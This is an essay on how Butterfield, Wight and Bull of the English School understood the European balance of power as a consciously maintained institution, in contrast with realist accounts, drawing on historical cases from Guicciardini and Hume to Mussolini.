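# The balance of power as a consciously maintained institution in English School thought

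## What a balance of power is and who the English School were

The balance of power is a condition among independent states in which none is strong enough to dictate to the rest. European governments made alliances and fought wars in its name for centuries, and scholars still disagree about what sustained it. Herbert Butterfield, Martin Wight and Hedley Bull, three central figures of the English School of international relations, held that the European balance lasted because statesmen shared an idea of it and worked to preserve it. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, tend to answer that balances form whether or not anyone has such an idea. Kenneth Waltz made the best-known version of this argument.

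### Balance, preponderance and anarchy

Bull took his definition from the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), Vattel described the balance as an arrangement of affairs in which no state can absolutely predominate and "prescribe laws to the others". He wanted to exclude preponderance, or hegemony, in which one power is strong enough to dictate to the rest.

A balance of power does not require states to be equally strong. Suppose three states have armies of five, four and three divisions. The largest is stronger than either neighbour, but it cannot dictate to them as long as they are able and willing to combine, since together they have seven divisions. The balance depends on a counterweight, whether in one state or in a coalition. With only two states, no coalition is possible, so the weaker must be close enough in strength to the stronger, through its own army or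 fortresses, that the stronger would lose more than it gained by trying to dictate.

A Swiss writer's interest in the balance of power is not surprising. A small state cannot hope to dominate the others, so it has every reason to want no other state to do so. According to Liberty Fund's *Vattel*, Swiss thinkers of the period distrusted plans for perpetual peace in Europe, whether under a benevolent hegemon or a federation. They thought Switzerland's chances were better under a balance between large commercial nations that needed Swiss mercenaries and money.

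Balances of this kind exist under what scholars of international relations call anarchy, which means the absence of a government above the states, not disorder. Bull paired anarchy with society in the title of his paper *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966). The paper cites *African Political Systems* (1940), in which the anthropologists Meyer Fortes and E. E. Evans-Pritchard discussed peoples who kept order without a central government. Since these peoples could keep order in this way, the lack of a world government did not by itself prove that states could not.

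For the English School, the degree of order among states depends on whether they form only a system or also a society. Buzan (2001), in *The English School*, quotes the standard definition, which Bull wrote with the former diplomat Adam Watson. States form an international system when each has to take the others' behaviour into account. They form an international society when they have also set up common rules and institutions by dialogue and consent, and recognise a common interest in keeping them. Two empires that watch each other's armies across a desert form a system. They begin to form a society once they exchange ambassadors, treat treaties as binding and agree not to harm each other's envoys.

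Bull used "institution" to mean a set of habits and practices, such as diplomacy, shaped towards common goals, rather than an organisation with a building and staff. Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, notes that Bull counted the balance of power as one of five such institutions.

The line between system and society is less clear than the definitions suggest. Jones (1981), in *The English school of international relations*, challenged it with difficult cases. Bull had placed nineteenth-century Turkey in the European system but outside the society. Jones responded with the case of Nazi Germany, which took part in the institution of war along with Britain and throughout the war observed some rules of international law, which Britain occasionally broke. Jones asked whether both states were members of international society or neither was, and whether a government that tolerates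 mob attacks on one embassy while guarding all the others takes its state wholly out of that society or only partly.

Buzan's account of the School offers a way around this, because he treats system and society as elements that are always present together, in varying strength. That seems right, but it makes it much harder to find a clean historical test of whether balances need shared norms. If membership is a matter of degree, scholars can't simply declare a group of states free of such norms, but have to name the norms and show how much they mattered.

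### The British Committee

Butterfield, Wight and Bull worked out much of their thinking in the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, a private discussion group that Butterfield founded. He was a Cambridge historian, a Methodist and Master of Peterhouse, and his book *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) attacked historians who tell the past as a story of progress. Kenneth Thompson, who had studied under Hans Morgenthau, the leading American realist of the day, offered the group funding from the Rockefeller Foundation in 1958, according to Hall (2002) in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*. By one account, Thompson had first approached the historian E. H. Carr, who refused.

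Butterfield was an odd founder for such a body because he had loudly criticised international relations as a university subject. At a conference in January 1949 he complained that the people who talked most about foreign policy were those who despised diplomatic history, and that the new subject was often "a form of self-indulgence rather than a discipline of the mind". By September 1958 he had come to accept that an analytical study of foreign policy was possible. He and Wight did not want "dabblers" or anyone with a merely journalistic interest. Butterfield also kept out diplomatic historians who would not question current assumptions, and he passed over his Cambridge colleague F. H. Hinsley for that reason. The first members were Butterfield, his former pupil Desmond Williams, Wight, and Wight's friend Donald MacKinnon.

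He wanted the group to consider ethics, and whether foreign policy "can be more than hand-to-mouth". This reflected a view of international order as a framework of half-hidden restraints on human greed. Hall gives an example that Butterfield used in 1951. A student who would never think of himself as a thief might be tempted to take a valuable manuscript if the college library guarded it badly, and a state's leaders might likewise be tempted to seize territory if they had the opportunity. In this example, the lock on the library door restrains the student more than his conscience does. Whether a balance of power is more like the lock or the conscience is one of the main questions in the later dispute.

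Buzan dates the Committee from 1959. It met about three times a year, in Cambridge, Oxford, London and Brighton, and its members included working diplomats as well as academics from several disciplines. Someone would present a paper and the others would debate it. Many of the papers were never published. The regular meetings ended in the mid-1980s, when Bull died.

Wight was the most productive of the early members. A conscientious objector in the Second World War, he had worked at Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, under the historian Arnold Toynbee, and from 1949 he taught at the London School of Economics (LSE). He was a perfectionist who finished few of his larger projects, so the Committee's practice of writing short papers may have suited him. He wrote nine papers for the Committee, by Hall's count in *Martin Wight*. Three appeared in its first book, three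 were published posthumously in *Systems of States* (1977), and three remained unpublished.

Bull came later and was much younger. He was an Australian who taught at the LSE and made his reputation in nuclear arms control. In *Remembering Hedley*, a volume about Bull's life and work, the historian Michael Howard recalls him rejecting liberal hopes for disarmament at a conference in 1960. Bull argued that in a world of mistrustful sovereign powers, the best anyone could do was to help them "to distrust one another a little less". He read "Society and Anarchy" to the Committee on 22 July 1961. Five years later Butterfield wrote in a letter that Bull, though not an original member, had "come to quite a leading position" because he saw the subject exactly as the founders had. Bull then spent two years running an arms control unit at the Foreign Office and ten as a professor in Canberra. In 1977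 he moved to a chair at Oxford and published *The Anarchical Society*, the fullest statement of his views on the balance.

Butterfield and Wight edited the Committee's first book, *Diplomatic Investigations* (1966). Its six contributors were Butterfield, Wight, Bull, Howard, MacKinnon and G. F. Hudson. According to the publisher's description of the 2019 reissue, the book contains twelve papers from the early meetings. Butterfield and Wight each wrote one titled "The Balance of Power". Morgenthau reviewed the book warmly and called it a healthy corrective to academic fashion, so the disagreement with realism had hardly divided scholars into hostile camps at this stage.

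None of these people set out to found an English School. Jones named it fifteen years after the book, in an article subtitled "a case for closure". He chose "English" with some malice. The writers liked to think of themselves as classical, but he thought they had abandoned Plato and Aristotle's question of how individuals should live together under a common authority. They also thought of themselves as British, but he found in them little trace of the British liberal tradition, to which Scots had contributed so much. His list of members also differs from the usual one today. It centres on the LSE, with Wight and his head of department, Charles Manning, as the founding thinkers and Bull among their successors. It omits Butterfield and includes Manning, who never belonged to the Committee. Buzan, writing twenty years later, begins the School with the Committee instead and thinks few readers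 would now accept Jones's version.

So the label "English School" covers people who did not choose it and did not agree about everything. Hall considers it an open question whether Butterfield belongs to the school or is better described as a Christian realist.

### Three kinds of balance

These writers could have meant more than one thing when they called the balance of power a conscious achievement. Two imaginary kingdoms, Arden and Brome, help to distinguish the possible meanings. They share a valley and are about equally rich, and in each case below their armies are about the same size.

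In the first case, both kings want the whole valley. Each raises as many regiments as his taxes will pay for, and because their tax revenues are about equal, so are their armies. Neither king can dictate to the other. Each sees the stalemate as a failure and will end it as soon as he can. The balance is an unintended by-product of two attempts at conquest, and Bull called this kind of balance "fortuitous".

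Now suppose that only the king of Arden has designs on the valley. The king of Brome would be content with what he has, but he counts Arden's regiments and sees that in a few years he will be taking orders. He raises taxes, fortifies the passes and looks for an ally beyond the mountains. The armies end up the same size as before, but this time somebody meant to prevent a preponderance. This is a separately sought balance. The king of Brome wants Arden held in check, for Brome's sake, and he has given no thought to holding Brome in check. If the king of Arden dies, leaves a child on the throne and a treasury that cannot pay the troops, nothing in Brome's policy tells its king to stop at the border. (Both kings may follow this policy at once, each arming only against the other, and the same will be true of both.)

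A jointly maintained balance also requires each king to think it good in itself that neither can dictate to the other, and to know that the other thinks so too. When the child inherits Arden, the king of Brome could take two border provinces with little loss. He leaves them alone, or he takes one and agrees that Arden should have something of equal value elsewhere. He expects the same restraint when his own heir is young. He restrains himself as well as his rival to preserve an arrangement that belongs to both of them.

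In ordinary years an observer could not tell these cases apart, because in each there are two armies and a quiet frontier, and neither side dictates to the other. The difference appears when one side is suddenly weak, and even then it takes some care to see. The king of Brome may leave the provinces alone only because he cannot afford the garrisons, or because he fears that his ally will change sides. A king who seeks only his own safety is just as capable of that prudence. To show that a balance was jointly maintained, one needs a ruler who could easily have gained and did not, and some evidence of why.

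Much writing on the subject uses a simpler contrast between a "conscious" balance and an "automatic" one. This does not separate the second of these stories from the third, because in both the king of Brome watches for preponderance and makes policy to prevent it. Bull's term "contrived", which he used for any balance that owes something to deliberate policy, also covers both. A historian who finds many dispatches in which ministers discuss the balance of power has therefore shown that the balance was not unintended, but not that the ministers shared it as a common good, since they may all have been talking about the need to restrain somebody else.

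The same ambiguity makes realism look easier to refute than it is. A realist can accept that rulers foresee threats and deliberately arm against them, as long as they act out of self-interest and not because of an agreed norm. Evidence of deliberate balancing therefore doesn't refute realism.

The two sides disagree about whether a balance is enough when each ruler seeks it separately. The obvious reason for doubt is that if every ruler restrains his rivals but not himself, whoever gets ahead will keep going, and the balance will last only until somebody gets lucky. Realists answer that self-restraint is unnecessary because others will supply the restraint. If Brome takes the two provinces, the kingdoms beyond the mountains will take fright and combine against it. This can't happen in a valley with two kingdoms and no outsiders. In a Europe of five or six great powers, there were usually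 others who could combine, but the question is whether they could be relied on to act in time when moved only by their separate interests.

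## Butterfield's view that rulers had to learn the idea

Butterfield thought rulers would reliably combine against a danger in time only if they had first learned to see it. In his 1966 essay "The Balance of Power" he argued that the idea did not exist in the ancient world. European rulers and their advisers worked it out slowly, as they learned to give up quick gains for long-term advantage. He inferred from this history that an international order is "not a thing bestowed by nature" and that people have to think it out and build it. Sharp explains in *The English School, Herbert Butterfield and Diplomacy* that Butterfield also thought such an order needed the kind of loyalty people give to their own countries. Without that loyalty, even a statesman who sincerely wanted to apply the rules would find them irrelevant.

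Butterfield returned to the subject in an article for the *Dictionary of the History of Ideas*, tracing the idea from Renaissance Italy to the eighteenth century. The blog IR Folks from Times Past reprints long extracts from the article.

### From Florence to Utrecht

Butterfield thought the Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini was the only Renaissance writer who had a conception of a balancing system. Guicciardini described how jealousies between the Italian states had made peace more stable, because the states watched each other so closely that none could gain an advantage by surprise. But he was explaining a situation that seemed unique, and he did not recommend it as a general policy.

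His friend Machiavelli was more of a disappointment. He often asked whether a state should stay neutral when its neighbours fight, and he knew that the winner might emerge dangerously strong. This is very close to the idea of the balance of power. But when he advised joining in, he argued that both sides lose respect for a neutral, so he treated the matter as one of prestige.

In the sixteenth century the Habsburgs ruled in Austria, Spain, Hungary, the Netherlands and much of Italy. The spread of their lands gave people a reason to look at Europe as a whole, and the French accused them of seeking "universal dominion". But Butterfield found surprisingly few explicit statements of the balance in this period. He warned against reading the idea into the conduct of England or Savoy, which may only have been trying to profit from their neighbours' quarrels. The warning is typical of Butterfield,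 who had criticised historians in *The Whig Interpretation of History* for reading modern ideas into the past.

Cardinal Richelieu, who directed French policy in the second quarter of the seventeenth century, mattered to Butterfield because he kept religion out of the aims of diplomacy. Richelieu was a Catholic, but he thought it desperately necessary to check Catholic Spain, and he tried to do so with as little harm to his Church as possible. A ruler who chooses his allies by religion can't easily change sides when power shifts, and Butterfield thought a mature theory of the balance required a policy like Richelieu's.

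Richelieu's successor, Mazarin, thought Venice made a fetish of the balance because it wanted nothing to change, but he was willing to use the idea when he too wanted nothing to change. In 1645 he made a treaty with Denmark in which the two powers promised, for the sake of trade, to preserve an "ancient and salutary equilibrium" in the Atlantic, the North Sea and the Baltic. Here the balance meant little more than the existing territorial arrangements. Butterfield found large numbers of references to the balance only after about 1650, which fits the date given in Andersen's *Genealogy of the Balance of Power* for its entry into public controversy.

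The decisive period was the personal rule of Louis XIV, after 1660. France had fought Habsburg dominion for generations, often on behalf of smaller states, and had now become the dominant power itself. Some governments were slow to notice and went on treating Spain as the common enemy. The French churchman François Fénelon, a critic of royal policy, drew the lesson that Butterfield considered most essential. He concluded that the distribution of power, rather than the wickedness of either nation, had made first Spain and then France the aggressor. A state that can act with impunity will drop its inhibitions, however moderate it has been. Fénelon answered the objection that a virtuous king might be in charge by saying that the king's virtue might last for a reign, but hardly longer.

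British policy in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14) followed this reasoning. Britain first supported the Habsburg candidate for the Spanish throne because the other candidate was a Bourbon, from the French royal house. In 1711 the Habsburg candidate inherited the Austrian lands and became emperor, so he would have posed the same kind of danger if he had also gained Spain. Britain then accepted the Bourbon. Butterfield thought that concern for the balance was paramount in the Utrecht settlement of 1713, and that by then the doctrine appeared repeatedly in dispatches and treaties. This is good evidence that governments sought a balance deliberately, but weaker evidence that they regarded it as a common good, since Britain would have had the same reasons to switch if it cared only about its own safety.

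### Europe as a field of forces

According to Butterfield, eighteenth-century theorists saw Europe as working almost like the heavens in Newton's astronomy. Every state, large or small, pulled on the others with a force related to its mass and its distance from them. If one state's mass changed substantially, the others had to adjust or the equilibrium would fail.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, if one body doubles in mass, its pull on a neighbour doubles too, and the neighbour would have to move about two-fifths further away to restore the original pull. States can't move away from each other, so their governments have to adjust by changing alliances.

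The analogy seems to contradict Butterfield's main thesis. A planet responds when another body grows heavier, without understanding gravity or needing to be persuaded. If states adjust in the same way, nobody needs to maintain the order. Butterfield answered that adjustment would be rapid, and might be regarded as automatic, if governments recognised their real interests and looked to long-term results. Because governments can be short-sighted, the theory might fail to describe what they actually do, and it then becomes a precept that they are urged to follow.

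This removes the contradiction, but the image no longer explains why Europe stayed in balance. It describes what would happen if governments saw clearly, and whether they do is the point in dispute. A realist could reply that fear is enough to make them see clearly. The encyclopedia entry *Balance of Power* raises the same difficulty, asking whether a balance can exist "if people are unconscious of the need to maintain it".

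Timing is Butterfield's best reason for doubting that a balance can arise on its own. Gravity acts without anyone's decision, whereas a coalition needs governments to recognise a danger, agree on it and raise troops. He thought it might be too late if they recognised the danger only after the aggressor had made a great advance, or even if they waited for it to reveal its intentions. The governments that wanted safety but still feared Spain while France was rising are an example of the delay he had in mind.

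Butterfield's own research gave him further reasons to distrust the mechanical picture. His book *The Peace Tactics of Napoleon* (1929) covers the negotiations of 1806 to 1808, and Sharp retells some of its stories. Andréossy, the French ambassador in Vienna, couldn't stand the Austrians and kept quiet about French motives so that they would fear an attack, even though his government was trying to win Austria as an ally as quickly as possible. If governments learn about each other through men like Andréossy, they may respond to forces that don't exist.

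In later life Butterfield hoped that scholars could draw a "diagram of forces" for international politics without claiming that such forces were natural or permanent. Hall found this in an unpublished 1968 paper, in which Butterfield also worried that readers of American theorists such as Thomas Schelling might mistake elegant models for advice and try to make the world fit them. Sharp thinks Butterfield did something similar himself in the 1966 essay, where he blurred the circumstances that states face with people's ideas about how to cope with them, which made it easy to treat rules of prudence as laws of motion.

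### Limited war and the defeated rival

Butterfield's advice follows from the picture of the balance as a set of forces. If the allies destroy an aggressor, they also remove the weight that held its neighbours in check. Fénelon therefore held that a nation could act against a predominant power even without a quarrel of its own, but that it must limit its aims and never destroy a state under the pretence of curbing it. He also warned that a power resisting an enemy may keep demanding more security until it seeks dominion itself. Butterfield put the same advice into maxims for diplomats, who should not exploit a victory too far and should remember that an enemy may later become an ally.

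The doctrine did not always call for restraint. Fénelon thought the security of many nations should override a country's own laws of succession. Some writers approved of attacking a state that was only a potential threat and had committed no offence, though the jurist Hugo Grotius disapproved.

Small states owed their independence to the balance of power, since they would disappear under a universal empire and become satellites under a defective balance. They also helped to maintain it, because they could change sides when a friendly power became a general threat. Some objected that a new Roman Empire would at least bring peace. The theorists replied that nobody could hold a supreme power to its promises, and that Europe's variety was worth having for its own sake. In Butterfield's account, the theorists understood by the end of the eighteenth century that the system existed to preserve liberty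 rather than to prevent war.

Butterfield believed that the Allies had forgotten the idea of a balance of power in the twentieth century. In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, he asked whether Russia was so much more virtuous than Germany that giving it an unchallenged hold over Central Europe was worth tens of millions of lives. He thought the safety of civilisation required both powers to exist as checks on each other.

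Sharp points out that this reasoning led Butterfield to believe that, at a certain stage in the war, the West ought to have helped Nazi Germany to go on fighting the Soviet Union. Sharp complains that Butterfield neglected the practical and moral problems of such a policy, and the complaint is fair. Butterfield himself said that the eighteenth-century balance assumed participants who were "like members of the same club" and shared a culture and a sense of values. It is harder to defend a rule against destroying a defeated power when that power is trying to destroy the club itself.

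### Sin and professional diplomacy

Butterfield's religion made Fénelon's argument attractive to him. Hall describes his view of human nature as milder than that of Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian and realist. Butterfield thought people were weak and prone to greed, not depraved, and that the trouble lay in the temptations of power. If even virtuous people misbehave when nothing restrains them, it makes no sense to rely on the virtue of a great power.

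Butterfield worried about self-righteousness even more than greed, because a government that thinks it is fighting wickedness has no reason to limit its aims or leave its enemy intact. He considered the greatest menace of his time to be a conflict between "giant systems of organized self-righteousness". He did not exempt his own side, and thought democracies had, if anything, been more warlike than kings. In 1960 he asked what would happen if Communism collapsed and left the United States as the only giant. These opinions made him unpopular. *Life* magazine attacked him for insisting that guilt was universal, and the historian A. J. P. Taylor called him a Christian cynic.

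They also complicate his earlier comparison with the student and the badly guarded manuscript. Butterfield thought that in a balanced Europe, moderating one's ambitions would become "second nature". A student who passes a locked library every day may eventually stop thinking about theft, so external restraint can produce something like a conscience. But Butterfield also thought the desire for conquest remained latent in every state and would return once that restraint was gone.

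His other essay in *Diplomatic Investigations*, "The New Diplomacy and Historical Diplomacy", was about the people who were to preserve this knowledge. After 1919 many believed that democracies needed a simpler and more open diplomacy than the old cabinets had practised. Butterfield replied that any rules of policy hold for democracies and monarchies alike, because causes have the same consequences for both. Centuries of experience ought therefore to have produced a body of wisdom that diplomats, and some citizens outside government, could learn. In the book's preface, Butterfield and Wight likewise described statecraft as a deposit of practical wisdom that grows very slowly.

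Butterfield valued diplomacy partly because it takes time. While the envoys talk, each side can calculate its chances without fighting, and argument may achieve something that force would not. He also wanted diplomats to have "imaginative sympathy", by which he meant taking an opponent's convictions seriously while remembering that most quarrels fade. Tim Dunne, a historian of the English School whom Sharp cites, found Butterfield's maxims vague and short of examples. It is also unclear what a well-trained diplomat should do when the other side has learned none of this.

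### Hume's Greeks

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had argued two centuries earlier, in *Of the Balance of Power* (1752), that the idea was too obvious to have escaped the ancients altogether. He noted that, according to Thucydides, this principle was behind the league against Athens that led to the Peloponnesian War. Athens later supported Thebes against Sparta until the Thebans won at Leuctra, then immediately switched to Sparta's side. The Athenians claimed to be acting from generosity, but Hume thought they were jealous of the victors. The Ptolemies of Egypt supported first the Achaeans and then Sparta, purely as a counterweight to Macedon.

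His best example is Hiero, king of Syracuse. Hiero was an ally of Rome, yet he sent help to Carthage when its mercenaries rebelled, because if Carthage fell, nothing would hold Rome back. The historian Polybius praised him and added the general rule that nobody should ever let one state become so strong that its neighbours cannot defend their rights against it.

Butterfield replied that Hume had mistaken isolated expressions of the idea for a fully developed system. States can unite against a strong neighbour without having any idea of a general balance. Under the later doctrine, governments were supposed to watch the whole of Europe, including quarrels they had no part in, and to accept limits on their own gains.

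Butterfield's reply is wrong about who first had the idea, because Polybius had already stated a rule that applies to any power that grows too strong and is close to Vattel's definition. The reply is stronger as a claim about a working doctrine, and much of the evidence for that comes from Hume. He admitted that Rome never met the general coalition that its conquests should have provoked. Hiero seemed to him the only prince in Roman history who understood the principle. Philip V of Macedon made an alliance with Hannibal that would have helped Carthage to conquer Italy, and Hume could find no ancient author who criticised it. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, takes a position between Hume's and Butterfield's. It says that the concept already existed in Greece, but that the struggle against hegemony became more than each state's own concern only from the sixteenth century.

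No ruler in Hume's examples holds himself back for the sake of the balance. Athens, Egypt and Syracuse were all restraining other powers, so the examples show, at most, states seeking a balance separately. Butterfield can accept all of them and still maintain that the jointly maintained balance was modern.

The Greek cases are more troublesome for Butterfield's belief that rulers had to learn the idea for a balance to last. Hume conceded that the Greek cities may have fought from rivalry and love of honour rather than from policy, but he thought the motive made no difference, because "the effects were alike" and every leading power met a confederacy. If rivalry was enough to produce a balance, rulers did not need to learn the idea. But Hume also noted that the cities were small and that sieges were very difficult, so the balance in Greece was fairly secure without much care. Butterfield's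 thesis is most defensible as a claim about places where conquest is easier and danger is harder to foresee.

Hume also doubted that modern rulers had learned much, since he thought the principle was well known among theorists of his day but had little more authority over governments than in antiquity. Charette, in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, argues that modern scholars misread Hume as a spokesman for a universal science of balancing, and that his defence of the balance belongs with his criticism of commercial wars. Hume approved of Britain's resistance to France but thought his countrymen fought on from "obstinacy and passion". Britain made peace in 1697 on terms that had been available in 1692, and in 1748 on terms it could have given in 1743. Hume attributed more than half of Britain's wars with France, and all its public debts, more to its own "imprudent vehemence" than to its neighbours'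 ambition.

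## Wight on the meanings of the term and the need for a common culture

Wight agreed with Hume that the policy of balancing power was plain common sense, but in his 1966 essay on the subject he distinguished nine meanings that statesmen and scholars had given the phrase "balance of power". *A Política do Poder*, the Portuguese edition of his *Power Politics* (1978), contains an earlier list of seven, with most of his historical examples.

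### Nine meanings

1. An even distribution of power. Machiavelli wrote that Italy had been more or less balanced before the French invaded in 1494.
2. The principle that power ought to be evenly distributed. During the American war, Catherine the Great assured George III that she never looked with indifference on a substantial gain or loss by any European state.
3. The existing distribution of power, and so any possible distribution. In 1942 Churchill wrote to his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that nobody could yet know how the balance of power would stand at the end of the war.
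4. The principle that the great powers should make equal gains at the expense of the weak. When Germany took the Chinese port of Kiaochow in 1897, Russia, France and Britain soon took a port each.
5. The principle that one's own side needs a margin of strength, in case power becomes uneven. As a young politician, Churchill argued that peace depended on the British navy remaining stronger than the German.
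6. A special role in keeping power even, which a state has when it "holds" the balance. In 1832 Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, told William IV how Britain had used Austria, Prussia and Russia to make France give way over Belgium, and had then used France to press the other three.
7. A special advantage in the existing distribution, which people also describe as "holding" the balance. An English politician rejoiced in 1704 that the victory at Blenheim had put the balance of Europe in Queen Anne's hands.
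8. Predominance. In 1797 Bonaparte told the French government that France held the balance of Europe and would tip it as it liked.
9. An inherent tendency of international politics to produce an even distribution. Rousseau thought that the balance existed whether or not anyone was aware of it, and that it could keep itself up.

Speakers easily shift from one meaning of "balance of power" to another. If power is evenly distributed and people like the results, they begin to say that it ought to be. According to Wight, eighteenth-century writers treated this principle as a kind of unwritten constitution of international society. Burke called it the customary law of Europe, and treaties often referred to it from the Utrecht settlement until Bismarck's time.

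The shift in the term's meaning from an even distribution of power to a margin of strength is dangerous, and Wight connected it with a change from a "multiple" to a "simple" balance. A multiple balance has three or more great powers without rigid alliances, and he compared it to a merry-go-round. Britain, for example, was allied with France and Austria against Spain in 1718, and with Prussia against France and Austria in 1756. A government that has misjudged its strength in such a system can look for another partner. After France and Russia allied against Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in 1892, the balance became simple, like a seesaw, and few potential partners were left. Neither side in a simple balance can measure the other's strength exactly, so each wants a little extra to avoid discovering in a war that it was slightly too weak. Wight noted that "balance" now has the same sense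 as in a bank balance, where people hope for a surplus.

Only one side can have the surplus. Suppose each wants to be ten per cent stronger than the other, and both start with 100 divisions. The first side raises its army to 110, so the second needs 121, and the first then needs about 133. No pair of armies will satisfy both governments, although each can sincerely say that it is defending the balance. When the writer Norman Angell heard Churchill make his argument about the navy, he asked a question that Wight says had no answer, presumably what the Germans should do if they reasoned in the same way.

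The claim to hold the balance also changes meaning. Other states may find it useful to have a power in the middle that supports the weaker side, but they cannot make it do so. If the middle power is weaker than the rivals, it can only mediate, and if it is as strong as they are, it may become an arbiter and pursue its own interests. Continental governments complained that Britain held the balance of Europe while establishing a colonial and naval hegemony, to which it refused to apply the principle. By 1901, when the Kaiser told the British foreign secretary that he was now the balance of power in Europe, the term had come to mean the opposite of what it first meant.

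Four of Wight's meanings, even distribution, existing distribution, special advantage and predominance, describe how power is arranged. The inherent tendency is a claim about what will happen. The other meanings are policies or roles that a government can adopt, and only these could be a shared practice. A policy can be a shared practice only if all the parties can follow it at once and want the others to follow it.

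The principle of even distribution meets this test, though governments may disagree about what counts as even. Seeking a margin fails it, as the growing armies show. Only one state at a time can hold the balance, but this role can be part of a shared practice if the others accept it. Equal aggrandisement also meets the test, but only among the great powers, who share a rule for dividing up other people's territory. That rule can make it harder for each of them to abstain. Maria Theresa of Austria had moral objections to the partition of Poland in 1772, but she took her share because Russia and Prussia had already agreed on it.

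Wight's list further weakens the evidence Butterfield drew from dispatches and treaties. A minister who wrote that his king must preserve the balance may have meant either that no state should dominate Europe or that his king needed more ships.

### Three traditions

Wight also thought that people disagreed about the balance because they disagreed about international politics as a whole. He sorted Western thought on the subject into three traditions in lectures he first gave at Chicago in 1956–57. Hall says Wight was standing in for Morgenthau at the time.

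Realists, such as Machiavelli and Hobbes, start from the struggle for power under anarchy. Rationalists, whom Wight associated with Grotius, accept that there is anarchy but point out that states also trade, negotiate and keep treaties, and so live in a society of a kind. Revolutionists, whom he associated with Kant, consider humanity the true community and existing states an obstacle to it. Wight found this attitude in the Reformation and in the French and Communist revolutions. The name "Rationalist" is confusing because Rationalists relied on custom at least as much as on reason, and "Grotian" is the usual alternative.

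Molloy (2003), in *The Realist Logic of International Society*, summarises how each tradition interprets the balance of power. Rationalists see it as a system for keeping order, in which governments reasonably pursue an equilibrium and the number of independent powers protects them all. Realists ask who benefits, because any balance satisfies some powers and not others, and the satisfied ones naturally call the existing arrangement a true balance. Revolutionists see the phrase as a way of confirming the authority of the satisfied powers.

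These readings were far apart in practice, as a conversation in Moscow in July 1940 shows. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, urged Stalin to help restore the European balance against Germany. Stalin replied that the so-called balance had oppressed both Germany and the Soviet Union, and that he would do what was necessary to prevent its return. He took Cripps's appeal to a common good as a defence of the arrangements that had suited Britain.

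Powers that reject the balance often change their minds when they are losing. Hitler said in 1941 that what Britain called the balance of power was only the disintegration of the Continent. After Stalingrad, German propaganda began to appeal to the balance against Russia. Wight also cites Napoleon, who sometimes claimed in exile on St Helena that his policy had aimed at a balance against Russia. These reversals suggest that even those who rejected the principle understood it well, but not that it restrained anyone who was winning.

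Wight told his students that his "prejudices" were rationalist, and that he had become more so while giving the lectures. Yet he called realism the "controlling disciplinary factor" in international politics and gave rationalism the milder role of civilising it. He did not expect the traditions to merge into one correct view. He put Morgenthau, usually considered a model realist, among the Grotians.

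### How much must states have in common?

The rationalist reading assumes that governments have enough in common to see the balance as theirs. In *Systems of States*, Wight argued that a states-system will not form without some cultural unity among its members. His main evidence was a comparison of three systems: the Greek cities and the kingdoms that succeeded them, the Chinese states before the first emperor united them in 221 BC, and modern Europe with its overseas extensions. Each grew up within a single civilisation. The Greek cities shared a language, gods and festivals such as the Olympic Games. European governments inherited the law and learning of Latin Christendom, and Wight traced their international society back to the church council held at Constance from 1414 to 1418.

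Wight was much less sure how much unity is enough. He asked whether governments need only a common code about matters such as war, hostages, asylum and the safety of envoys, or also deeper religious or political beliefs in common, without which they would not keep to the code. He did not settle the question. The answer matters because strangers can learn a code by dealing with each other for long enough. If deeper beliefs are necessary, they would have to convert each other first, and European governments fought long wars over religion while belonging to the same system.

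Three cases are not many, and the thesis is partly true by definition. Wight identified states-systems by their regular means of communication, such as messengers, conferences, a diplomatic language and trade. His definition is therefore closer to Bull's international society than to Bull's bare system. States that armed and combined against each other without any of these means would hardly have entered Wight's comparison, so they could not have counted against his conclusion.

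The thesis therefore does not imply that strangers cannot balance one another. Wight's own examples in *Power Politics* show that they can. He says that the Iroquois, who had no part in the heritage of Latin Christendom, held the balance between the French and the English in North America in the first half of the eighteenth century. They would have needed only to see that two European neighbours were safer than one. He also counts Turkey, along with Austria, Russia, Prussia and Sweden, as a member of the eighteenth-century balance in eastern Europe. In these cases the parties needed to agree, at most, on which of their neighbours was the most dangerous.

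Maintaining a balance jointly requires more of governments than seeking one separately. A government that leaves a weak rival alone because it expects the same restraint later has to know what the rival regards as a gain, what it would accept as fair compensation and whether it thinks a promise binds the next ruler. Governments from one civilisation can take much of this for granted, while those from different civilisations have to work it out and may get it wrong when a mistake would do the most harm. If Wight is right about culture, such governments could seek a balance separately but would find it hard to maintain one together. This is my extension of his thesis, not something he states.

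A common culture did not make a balance last. In *Systems of States* Wight examined "triangles" of three dominant powers, and Molloy draws attention to their bleak "unremitting suspicion, tension, hostility". In one pattern, two of the three combine to defeat the third and, after an uneasy period of cooperation, turn on each other. The triangle may form again if a new power can enter from outside; otherwise, the contest should end with a single master. Both the Greek and the Chinese systems ended under an empire, even though their members shared a culture.

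### Law or policy

In *Power Politics* Wight came close to describing the balance as a law. He called the policy an application of the law of self-preservation and illustrated it with three powers, the first of which attacks the second. The third would itself be in danger if the second lost too badly, so it will support the weaker side if it looks far enough ahead. This example requires neither a common culture nor a wish to preserve the system. Wight used similar language in a 1949 talk on the United Nations, reprinted in *Foreign Policy and Security Strategy* (edited by David Yost, 2023). There he expected "the operation of the balance of power", not the Security Council, to decide issues of peace and war.

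He had doubts about the law, however. The number of great powers had fallen as international society spread from Europe to the rest of the world, so the law might be weakening. The histories of Greece and China made him wonder whether there was a second, slower but stronger law by which power eventually concentrates in one place. The idea of a law had also come to be used without implying an even distribution of power. Some historians used it to describe perpetual shifts in the balance, and one of them held that the balance among the Hellenistic kingdoms had produced almost uninterrupted war.

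Wight concluded that one cannot separate the balance as something that happens from the balance as something politicians bring about. He borrowed the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's remark that no political law enforces itself, and that a community has to devise the means of enforcing it. His chief example of failure is Mussolini. Germany's conquest of western Europe in 1940 put both Britain and Italy in mortal danger, and Italy could have joined Britain as a counterweight. But Mussolini hated Britain, assumed that it would lose and saw a chance of quick gains from France. He understood how greedy Hitler was and attacked southern France partly to deal with him as an equal, but Italy ended the war occupied and ruined.

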